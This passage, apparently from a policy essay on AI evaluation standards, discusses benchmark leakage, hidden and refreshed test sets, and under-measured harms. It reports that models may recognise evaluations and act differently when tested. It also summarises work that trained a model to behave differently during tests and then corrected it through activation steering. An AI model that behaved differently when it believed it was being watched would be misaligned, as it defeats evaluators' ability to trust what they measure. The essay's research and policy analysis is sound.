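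Famous benchmarks may be especially easy for models to recognize. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists memory of well-known tests, including SWE-bench, among the ways models detect that they are being tested. A standard that made one test famous would therefore make that test easier to recognize.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues of reasoning models that remark on being tested, which found little change in how those models then behaved. This is reassuring about the models studied, but it can't rule out an effect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. The paper also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment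 because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. Declining was probably the right decision, but it left the public without a result.

### Keeping the questions private

#### Hidden test sets

Evaluators can guard against leaks by keeping test questions secret. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes some of the visual puzzles in its ARC-AGI benchmark for practice and keeps others private for scoring. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on the public puzzles from the benchmark's first version, and the foundation then measured it at 94% on private ones. The model probably had not memorized those answers, though practice on similar puzzles may have helped. NIST is setting up a "sequestered" testing environment for researchers, which could serve a similar purpose.

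But outsiders cannot check secret questions for mistakes. OpenAI's reviewers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading the instructions, the hidden tests and the original fixes. If only one organization had held those files, everyone else might have kept treating correct solutions as failures. A private test also gives its owner considerable power, especially if the owner is a developer.

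#### Refreshed tasks

Test makers can write new tasks regularly, so that models have had little or no chance to see them beforehand. But scores might then fall only because the new tasks are harder. To check, testers need to run some of the same models on both sets, which costs money and requires the old models to remain available. Epoch AI did this in February 2026 after a major upgrade to its SWE-bench setup raised scores significantly. It gave the new setup its own version number, retested the most important models, and stopped showing the older results by default.

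#### Public methods with private questions

A better arrangement is to publish almost everything except the questions now in use. Outsiders could read the instructions for task writers, the harness, the grading rules and a set of examples. When the organizers replaced a set of questions, they could publish the old one with its answers. Researchers could then estimate how many tasks had been faulty, although the scores would already have influenced decisions by then. While a set was still secret, a second team with access to it could look for errors. Detailed questions about making a biological weapon would have to stay secret even after they were replaced.

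OpenAI also favours privately written tasks. For its GDPval benchmark, professionals write tasks from their own occupations, and trained reviewers grade the results. But if the company keeps such a test private, outsiders have to trust the score it reports. Arnav proposes that companies give their private tests to independent organizations, which would also run them on competitors' models and publish only the results. He also wants developers to submit each model at least a week before launch. That might be enough time for a coding benchmark, but not for a study of how much a model helps people over several months.

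#### What secrecy cannot fix

Keeping test questions secret stops a model from recognizing them from memory, but it may still notice that a situation looks artificial. Testers can make the tasks more like ordinary use or compare the results with records of what the model does for real users. Measuring cars on the road exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, and an evaluator embedded in an AI company may be able to run a similar check using the company's logs.

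Another option is to adjust the model's internal activations, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarizes 2025 work in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its activations until it behaved as it did with real users. Access to a model's internals can therefore make a test more valid, although publishing the test questions can reduce its validity.

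### Harms that are hard to measure

A standard can also draw attention to whatever is easiest to measure. In the interviews by Reuel and colleagues, one developer's employee said that sensitive content, such as hate speech, gets more attention because companies know how to measure it, while other social impacts are "fairly nebulous". Sensitive content was also the subject that both developers and outsiders reported on most consistently. A law that required companies to report only what they could score reliably would probably increase this imbalance.

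Adding more benchmarks won't necessarily help. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people's choices about which kinds of benchmark to create are probably systematically biased, and that combining many benchmarks may not cancel out those biases. For example, twenty coding tests can measure a model's coding ability precisely without showing how the model affects job applicants.

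Developers also neglect some risks for reasons other than difficulty. They used to report their models' environmental impact fairly often, then largely stopped, although electricity use is easier to measure than bias. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies did not want to look bad. In cases like this, a mandatory standard would widen the range of risks that companies report.

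For harms without a good test, a standard report could include a required section on what the developer looked for, whom it consulted and what it left unexamined. Companies might fill this section with empty phrases, and the work would burden small developers more than Google. But readers would learn more from "not evaluated" under privacy or moderation labour than from a report that never raises the subject. The section would also fit Solaiman's view that bias tests cannot be fully standardized, because every company would have to address the same subjects but could use different tests.
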